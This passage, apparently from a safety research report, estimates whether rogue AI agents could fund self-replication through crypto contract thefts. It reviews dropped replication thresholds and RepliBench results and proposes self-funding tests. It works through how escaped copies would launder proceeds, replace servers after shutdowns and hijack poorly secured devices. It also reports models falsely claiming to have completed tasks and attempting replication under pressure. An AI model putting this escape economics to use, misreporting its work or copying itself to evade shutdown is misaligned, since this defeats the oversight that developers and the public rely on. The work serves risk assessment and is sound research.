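One way to estimate the largest possible population is to start from the money available, ignoring how well any single agent steals. Hacken counted $228 million in thefts through contract flaws in the third quarter of 2026, or $912 million a year at that rate. Suppose agents took 10% of that, an invented share, and could spend 60% of what they took. They would have about $55 million. That would pay for about 310 nodes (2,500 GPUs) at the old rent of $175,000 per node, or 223 nodes (about 1,800 GPUs) at $245,000.

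But thieves took an unusually large amount in the third quarter. They took only $86.2 million through contract flaws in the first quarter, in 28 incidents, according to BeInCrypto's *Hacken’s Q1 2026 Report Shows Where Web3 Security is Still Lacking*, and $87.7 million in the second, according to Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security Report*. At the average rate for the first three quarters, the yearly total would be about $536 million. Much of the third-quarter increase probably came from the Tectonic theft, and the thief couldn't keep most of the proceeds.

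Other trackers give quite different totals for contract flaws. The table applies the same 10% share, 60% spendable share and $245,000 rent to each.

| Basis for the yearly total | Taken through contract flaws | Nodes | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiK, first half of 2026, doubled | $303 million | 74 | 590 |
| Hacken, first three quarters, scaled to a year | $536 million | 131 | 1,050 |
| Hacken, third quarter, times four | $912 million | 223 | 1,790 |
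| Sypalo and Syrotin, first half of 2026, doubled | $1,057 million | 259 | 2,070 |

The first and last rows cover the same six months. Sypalo and Syrotin probably count the $292 million KelpDAO theft as a contract exploit, but Hacken does not. Without it, their half-year total would fall from $529 million to about $237 million, much closer to CertiK's $152 million.

The share that agents could take matters more than the choice of tracker, because nobody has measured that share and the number of nodes is proportional to it. On the third-quarter basis, agents could pay for only 22 nodes if they took 1%, and about 2,200 if they took everything. They would need about 56% of the $912 million to reach the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, the level METR's researchers disagreed about.

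Thefts from personal wallets could add to these totals. Chainalysis put them at $713 million in 2025, according to The Block. If the agents stole a tenth of that and could spend the same share of it, they could pay for about 175 more nodes, but they would have to carry out nearly 16,000 thefts a year.

A node can also run more than one agent. If each ran about 20, as in the earlier memory example, 223 nodes could run about 4,500 agents. That would increase the number of agents but not the money available to pay for them.

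Most copies would also earn nothing in a given year. At the third-quarter rate, thieves exploit about 284 contracts a year, and a tenth of those is 28. With 28 thefts shared among 223 nodes, each node would succeed once every eight years on average, and about 88% would steal nothing in any one year.

The copies would therefore have to share their money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements, which they present mainly as ways for a developer to profit from an agent's offspring. Each copy can keep its own wallet, all copies can share one, or each can keep its own and pay part of its surplus into a shared one. With separate wallets, most of the 223 nodes would lose their funding before they had stolen anything. A shared wallet would even out the income, but one freeze or one stolen key could cut off the whole population. The mixed arrangement would reduce that risk but leave some copies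 short of money.

### Why copies compete for the same money

A thief can empty a contract only once, so two copies of a model that find the same flaw earn no more together than one would alone, and they pay twice the rent for computing. A hundred copies could divide up the contracts and search them much sooner, which would help them reach flaws before other thieves, but they still couldn't find flaws that the model isn't capable of finding.

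A simple calculation shows where growth would stop. Let *P* be the total amount that thieves take in a year, *N* the number of nodes that agents run, and *M* the searching power of all their rivals, measured in nodes. If everyone is equally good and their successes are independent, each node earns *kP*/(*N* + *M*). Adding nodes stops being worthwhile when that falls to the yearly rent *c*, so

*N* = *kP*/*c* − *M*.

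With *P* at $912 million and *k* at 0.6, the first term is about 2,230. If the rivals had the searching power of 2,000 nodes, up to about 230 agent-run nodes could cover their rent, close to the result for a 10% share. If the rivals had the power of 2,300 nodes, none could. Assuming a 10% share therefore means guessing how much searching power the rivals have.

This calculation probably overstates the agents' prospects, because copies that find the same flaws don't succeed independently. Human rivals, who don't need the income to survive, could also keep searching after the agents had stopped making a profit.

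Finding a flaw first doesn't guarantee getting the money either. Other people can often see a transaction before the blockchain confirms it, and software can copy a profitable one and get the copy processed first. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (2023) estimates that an advanced imitator could have made $149 million this way, against $13.9 million for a simpler one. These figures cover profitable transactions in general, not just thefts, but they still mean that an agent could pay for a long search and lose the proceeds to somebody who had done no searching. Copies of one agent could also take money from each other if they failed to coordinate.

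Shutdowns would reduce the population further, because replacing a copy costs money. Suppose each shutdown costs half a month's rent, about $10,200, in deposits and unused prepaid time. If copies last 50 days on average, keeping one node running would take 7.3 replacements a year, adding about $74,000 to the $245,000 annual rent. The $55 million would then support about 171 nodes instead of 223. If copies last only 10 days, replacements would cost more than the rent, and the money would support only about 89 nodes.

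To meet the persistence condition, the agents would also have to find new servers to replace those they lose. Maintaining 171 nodes that last 50 days each would require more than three new rentals a day. Maintaining 89 nodes that last 10 days each would require almost nine a day, and sellers could refuse any of them.

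## What should a capability threshold on self-funding measure?

A capability threshold on self-funding should measure how long a model could keep itself running on its own income, and how many copies that income could support. No major developer's safety framework appears to set such a threshold today. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind once had thresholds that covered replication but have since removed or downgraded them, while models' scores on replication tests have risen steeply.

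### Thresholds that developers dropped

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish such frameworks and to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable. Each company could choose which abilities to test, so none of them had to test for replication, although governments at the same summit named replication as an ability that could pose severe risks.

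Some early frameworks came close to a threshold on self-funding. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, had a level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain extra copies of itself on rented hardware. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, put the ability to survive profitably and replicate in the wild at its highest risk level. A model that could copy itself but not cover its costs wouldn't have met that description.

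Anthropic used a looser test. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, it asked whether a model could make meaningful progress towards "accumulating resources, exploiting software security vulnerabilities, deceiving humans, and surviving autonomously". A model could make progress towards all of these and still lose money every month.

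Air and colleagues describe how three AI companies later weakened or removed their thresholds for autonomous replication. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed it as a trigger for ASL-3, a package of stronger safeguards. Version 2.0, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI's second framework moved replication from its "tracked" abilities to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer affects whether OpenAI can release it. Google DeepMind removed its replication level in a February 2025 revision.

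OpenAI places an ability in its tracked category only if it meets several conditions, including that the harm is plausible, severe and measurable, and it judged that replication did not yet qualify. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy also introduced a threshold for automating AI research, which suggests the company's concern had moved from whether a model could survive on its own to whether it could speed up the development of better models.

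There is a reasonable case for these changes, because replication does little damage by itself and a model capable enough to fund itself by theft would probably reach a hacking threshold first. But a hacking threshold doesn't measure whether a model can rent a server, launder money or avoid being shut down. When a model crosses it, the developer could respond by restricting what customers may ask the model to do, which wouldn't help if somebody stole the weights. Kinniment and colleagues designed their 2023 threshold with stolen weights in mind.

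### What RepliBench found

The most detailed public test of replication comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running without being shut down. AISI worked down from these to 20 evaluations, or task families, each containing several tasks. (It gives the total number of tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.)

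Several of the task families concern money and computing. In one, an agent has to open an account with Amazon's cloud service and complete simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to pass a simple identity check with a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card. Other tasks involve creating a Bitcoin wallet and sending a payment. AISI ran all of them in a closed environment and simulated outside services where it could.

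AISI tested seven leading models, which did well on tasks with clearly defined steps, such as navigating a cloud provider's website, renting a server of the right size and handling cryptocurrency payments. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the identity check, often because it tried to draw the ID card from scratch with simple graphics code. AISI expected newer image generators to improve that result substantially. The models also struggled to set up agents that would keep running, and to extract weights from behind realistic defences.

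Air and colleagues report that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families and on the hardest versions of 9 families. These scores count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 6.7% of attempts has a 50% chance of solving the task. This scoring is fair for an attack that an agent can rehearse in private, but too generous for an identity check, where a few failures could lead a company to block the agent.

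AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on them, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. AISI says those 11 evaluations cover weights, computing, installation and persistence. It doesn't list money separately, so the rise to 60% may be weak evidence about models' ability to earn money.

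AISI also published results from the third quarter of 2025 for the top five models in each area. The models were best at obtaining computing power and money and worst at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. This is some evidence against the view that money is the main obstacle for rogue agents, though the money tasks may be easier than earning money outside the laboratory.

AISI considers current models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) likewise says the results come from controlled tests, not real-world use. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate or would try to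 do so unprompted. Failing one of RepliBench's essential tasks probably means that a model can't replicate, but passing them all doesn't establish that it can, because it might still fail to put the tasks together.

A capability threshold doesn't have to settle whether models would try to replicate spontaneously, because a person who had the weights could tell the model to do it. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI had no evidence yet of models making spontaneous attempts. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate, but only under operational pressure and with access to a group of servers.

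AISI doesn't appear to have published newer RepliBench scores, but other groups have tested more recent models. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) asked models to write a "genome", a self-replicating program, and counted an attempt as successful if the program's copy could produce another working copy. Five leading models succeeded, as did two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. None of the 18 models run on the researchers' own machines succeeded. The provider's content filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5. Writing such a program is only one part of replication and requires no income, but the result suggests that the technical part of copying no longer requires one of the very best models.

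### Is money the bottleneck?

The argument for a separate threshold on earning ability has three premises:

1. Every copy of a rogue agent costs money for as long as it runs.
2. An agent without an owner has nobody else to pay.
3. Earning money is a distinct skill, which a model can lack even if it can do everything else that replication requires.

If all three are true, an agent that can't earn will stop when its starting money runs out, however good it is at copying itself. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes payment systems for AI agents, uses the same reasoning in saying that agents without financial autonomy "remain dependent on human sponsors". Kinniment and colleagues also made earning money a necessary part of replication.

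The first premise is true of rented machines, but the monthly bill ranges from about $1,130 for an agent that buys tokens to $20,700 for one that rents a node. The second is weaker, because someone who released an agent on purpose could keep paying for it, and agents can attract gifts. The tests give the third some support. Claude Opus 4.6 installed working copies of a model in most of its attempts, while GPT-5 made only $218, before laundering losses, from searching thousands of contracts. But these were different models doing different tasks, and Claude had a much easier target.

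Marino and Juels would go further and treat mere access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability. They recommend testing agents' blockchain abilities before release. The tests make sense, but access is a poor threshold. The models tested in RepliBench already handled cryptocurrency payments well, so almost any capable agent would now cross it, whether or not the agent could support itself.

A threshold on earning could also create false confidence. If a developer found that its model could earn $50,000 a month, it still wouldn't know whether the model could keep a server, which Qu and colleagues identify as the weak point of funded agents.

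### Is money easy to get?

The same running costs can also support the view that money is a minor obstacle. An agent that buys tokens needs $1,130 a month, which is less than many people earn from casual online work. A model that could plan a project, notice its mistakes and change course could presumably earn that much by freelancing, collecting bug bounties, asking for donations or stealing. If nearly every model with enough general autonomy to survive could also cover its costs, a separate earning threshold would add nothing, and developers should measure general autonomy instead.

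Some agents have already received far more than they would need. Marino and Juels describe Terminal of Truths, an agent that held a meme token, a cryptocurrency based on a joke, in a wallet it had been given. The agent promoted the token until the holding was worth more than $1 million. If the agent could have spent the full amount, it would have covered a token-buying agent's bills for more than 70 years. But selling the whole holding would probably have pushed the price down, and few agents could repeat a success that depended so much on novelty.

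Honest work may also become less profitable as models improve, because a freelance agent would compete with companies selling the same models' work at close to cost. If a customer can run a suitable model for $1 an hour, they have little reason to pay an anonymous agent much more than that, and the agent still has to pay for its server, tools and failed jobs. Agents could still profit for a while from customers who don't know how to use AI themselves, but a growing population of agents would need income that legitimate companies don't compete for, most obviously from crime.

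A model's general autonomy can also differ from its ability to earn money. The models in RepliBench could find and rent servers but failed every identity check. In the a16z crypto test, the agent found the main flaw in contracts but often gave up because it had underestimated the profit. Developers often measure autonomy with long software projects, which might not reveal either failure.

The argument is strongest for a single agent that costs around $1,000 a month to run. Getting money is probably not the hardest part for that agent, and a general test would catch most of the models that matter. The argument is much weaker for an agent that needs a $20,700 node, and weaker still for a population of hundreds of agents.

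### Does hijacking make income irrelevant?

An agent that breaks into computers doesn't have to pay for them. If it can do this often enough to replace the machines it loses, it can spread without income, and a test of earning ability would miss it. Someone who accepts this would measure how well models hack and copy themselves, as Air and colleagues did, and ignore money.

Anthropic's latest experiments give this argument some support. The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested whether models could find vulnerable devices, copy themselves onto them and continue without human help. The tests focused on poorly secured household devices, such as smart appliances and televisions that run Android. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete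 the whole sequence. In simplified tests with some security steps removed, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it.

Anthropic warned that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. It expected such systems to spread slowly and to rely on widely available, badly protected machines. The 2026 prediction builds on successes in tests that had removed some of the difficulty.

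Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, is similarly cautious about Air and colleagues' results. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and thinks the results could look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He also points out that copying 100 GB to every new machine would be very noticeable.

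The second objection is much stronger for large models than for small ones. Mistral Large 4 takes up 525 GB, while a model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 GB at 4 bits, less than a sixth of O'Reilly's figure. A home network may also have nobody monitoring it. A small model can therefore spread more quietly, but it runs on weak hardware and is less able to find new flaws once defenders fix the old ones.

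Cash income is a bad measure on its own because an agent can also get computing power by hijacking machines. A test could value those machines at what they would cost to rent. A server with one H100, kept for the ten days that companies typically take to detect an intruder, would provide computing worth $840 at October 2026 rents. An agent that hijacked one such server a month would get a third of the computing that a single GPU provides when run continuously. Kinniment and colleagues allowed for such resources in 2023, when they defined the second part of replication as using "money or other resources" to obtain computing power.

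That approach also makes the disagreement between the three arguments easier to test. An agent needs enough computing to keep going, and the outcome is the same whether it earns, steals or hijacks that computing. A threshold that counted only one source could miss an agent that combined several, for example by running a small model on hijacked devices and buying tokens from a better one for difficult problems.

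### Four ways to keep score

There are at least four ways to express the result of a self-funding test as a number:

- **Gross dollars:** the value of everything the agent takes.
- **Profit over model fees:** the gross amount minus what the agent spent on running its model.
- **Spendable proceeds per dollar of running costs:** the amount left after freezing and laundering, divided by everything the agent spent, mostly on computing.
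- **Months survived:** how long the agent lasts on a limited reserve if it has to pay its bills on time.

Xiao and colleagues used the first two. In their zero-day search, GPT-5 passed one measure by making a profit of $218 after fees. But if it could have spent only 80% of the takings, it would have failed another, because it would have had 85 cents for every dollar of fees.

Three invented agents show how far the results can differ. Each starts with enough money for three months:

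- The late agent rents a node and steals $1 million in the ninth month, of which it could spend 60%.
- The frozen agent rents a node and steals $300,000 in the first month but can spend only 30% of it.
- The steady agent buys tokens and steals $2,500 every month, of which it can spend 60%.

The first three measures below cover a full year and assume that testers pay any bills the agent can't. Under the last measure, the agent stops when it runs out of money.

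| Agent | Gross dollars | Profit over model fees | Spendable per dollar of costs | Months survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | $1,000,000 | $755,000 | $2.42 | 3 |
| Frozen | $300,000 | $55,000 | $0.36 | 7 |
| Steady | $30,000 | $21,240 | $1.33 | at least 12 |

The late agent does best on three measures but would shut down six months before its theft. The frozen agent makes a profit on paper but could never pay its rent for long. The steady agent takes the least money and is the only one still running at the end of the year. A threshold of $100,000 gross would flag the two agents that fail but not the one that survives.

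The gross dollar amount stolen is the easiest result to check, doesn't depend on a guess about laundering, and measures the harm to victims. A developer worried mainly about theft by its customers would want to know it. But it is a poor guide to self-funding, especially when a test gives the agent a starting fund far larger than anything it could obtain.

Spendable proceeds are closer to what an agent needs, but testers can't measure them directly without laundering real money. They would have to rely on data from human thefts, for which estimates of the spendable share range from about 30% to 80%. A model that scored $2 gross per dollar of costs could have between 60 cents and $1.60 to spend for each dollar of costs. To be cautious, a developer could use the high end of the range when deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold.

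Months survived is the best of the four measures because it reflects both the size and the timing of income. However, it also depends on the starting reserve. With $20,700 and no income, an agent that rents a node could last one month, while an agent that buys tokens could last 18. Testers should either give each agent enough to cover the same number of months of its own costs, as in the table, or subtract the months that the reserve alone would cover.

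*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 in which agents hold their own wallets, create tokens to pay their running costs and produce successor agents. The agents depended on their income to survive, and observers documented both survival and extinction under real market pressure. Of the agents reported so far, these come closest to self-funding, although people built the system for them and they raised money from willing buyers instead of stealing it.

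A test involving theft would have to be a simulation. Testers could place a few vulnerable contracts among thousands of sound ones, charge the agent for every model token and hour of computing it uses, delay its proceeds by several weeks and freeze some at random. They could also include simulated rival thieves who could take the money first. Each of these features exists in some form in published tests or in the record of human thefts, but no published test appears to combine them.

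Such a test would be expensive. To be 95% confident that a model has less than a 5% chance of surviving a year, testers would need 59 runs with no survivors. If the agent buys tokens, a year-long run would cost $13,560, and all 59 would cost about $800,000. With rented nodes, the total would be $14.7 million. Skipping the agent's waiting periods would reduce the cost. Large developers could afford the test for an important release, but independent researchers probably couldn't.

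A model can also score low because it doesn't try. AISI saw models claim to have completed tasks they hadn't started, refuse after noticing that they were in a simulation, and skip steps that seemed unethical. Kinniment and colleagues had human overseers override refusals to measure ability rather than willingness. In one phishing test, the overrides affected about 6% of the agent's actions. Tests for a threshold should treat refusals similarly, since AISI found that basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusal training from open-weight models. The same would presumably apply to stolen weights.

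### Survival and growth

Surviving alone and supporting a growing population are different abilities and should have different thresholds. AISI notes that the effects of replication could range from a minor annoyance, such as "a particularly malignant spam bot", to costly cyberattacks. A single agent that covers its own costs might cause little harm for years. Kinniment and colleagues were more worried about thousands or millions of copies, which could spend their money on making more copies and improving themselves.

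Both thresholds can use the same calculation. Let *I*(*N*) be the total monthly income, including the rental value of hijacked machines, that *N* copies obtain from the same set of opportunities, and let *c* be the monthly cost of each copy. The largest population that can support itself is the largest *N* for which

*I*(*N*) ≥ *Nc*.

A model passes the survival test if it can support one copy with enough margin to get through bad months. A growth threshold would require it to support some much larger number of copies, *N*. The difference matters because income rarely rises in proportion to the number of copies. In a hypothetical case, one copy earns $3,000 a month, four earn $5,000 between them and ten earn $6,000, because they keep finding the same flaws. If each copy costs $1,130 a month, one makes a comfortable profit and four just cover their costs, but ten lose $5,300 a month.

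Testers could measure this by running several copies on the same simulated contracts, which published tests of theft have not done. How many copies would count as dangerous is a matter of judgement. A developer might prefer to set its threshold far below the 10,000 H100s that METR's researchers disagreed about, to give itself time to respond.

A growth threshold should also require that the population can replace the copies that people shut down. RepliBench partly covers this with its tests of installation and persistence. The models of 2025 were probably some way from the growth threshold, even if some were closer to funding a single copy.

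The two thresholds could lead to different safeguards. A model that could survive alone might justify better protection of its weights and a plan for tracing escaped copies. If the model could also support a growing population of copies, a developer might reasonably delay an open-weight release, since the developer could not withdraw the weights afterwards.

### How to count one large theft

Suppose a developer runs 50 one-year simulations of a token-buying model. The model steals $10 million in one run and nothing in the other 49, an average of $200,000 a year. If it could spend 60% of that, it would have almost nine times its running costs. It would easily pass a test based on averages, even though it supported itself in only 2% of the runs.

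A survival threshold should count the lucky run as one survivor out of 50. Income can be treated similarly, by counting each year's takings only up to that year's costs. The average would then fall from $120,000 of spendable money to $271, or 2% of that year's costs. A median would ignore the theft completely, which goes too far because the run shows that the model is capable of it.

The case for giving large thefts more weight depends on how many agents might be loose. If 100 agents each had an independent 2% chance of a large theft in a year, the chance that at least one would succeed is 87%. Copies of one model tend to find the same flaws, so their chances are not independent and the true figure is probably lower. Still, a developer releasing open weights can't know how many people will set agents loose, and a 2% chance per agent that looks acceptable with one agent may not be acceptable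 with a thousand.

One large theft would also affect growth differently from survival. The $6 million left after freezing and laundering could run a single token-buying agent for more than 400 years or rent 24 nodes for one year. Renting the nodes would create a population large enough to cause trouble, but it would need another theft of the same size when the year ended. A growth threshold could therefore treat such a theft as a temporary expansion and measure whether the larger population could find its own income within that year.
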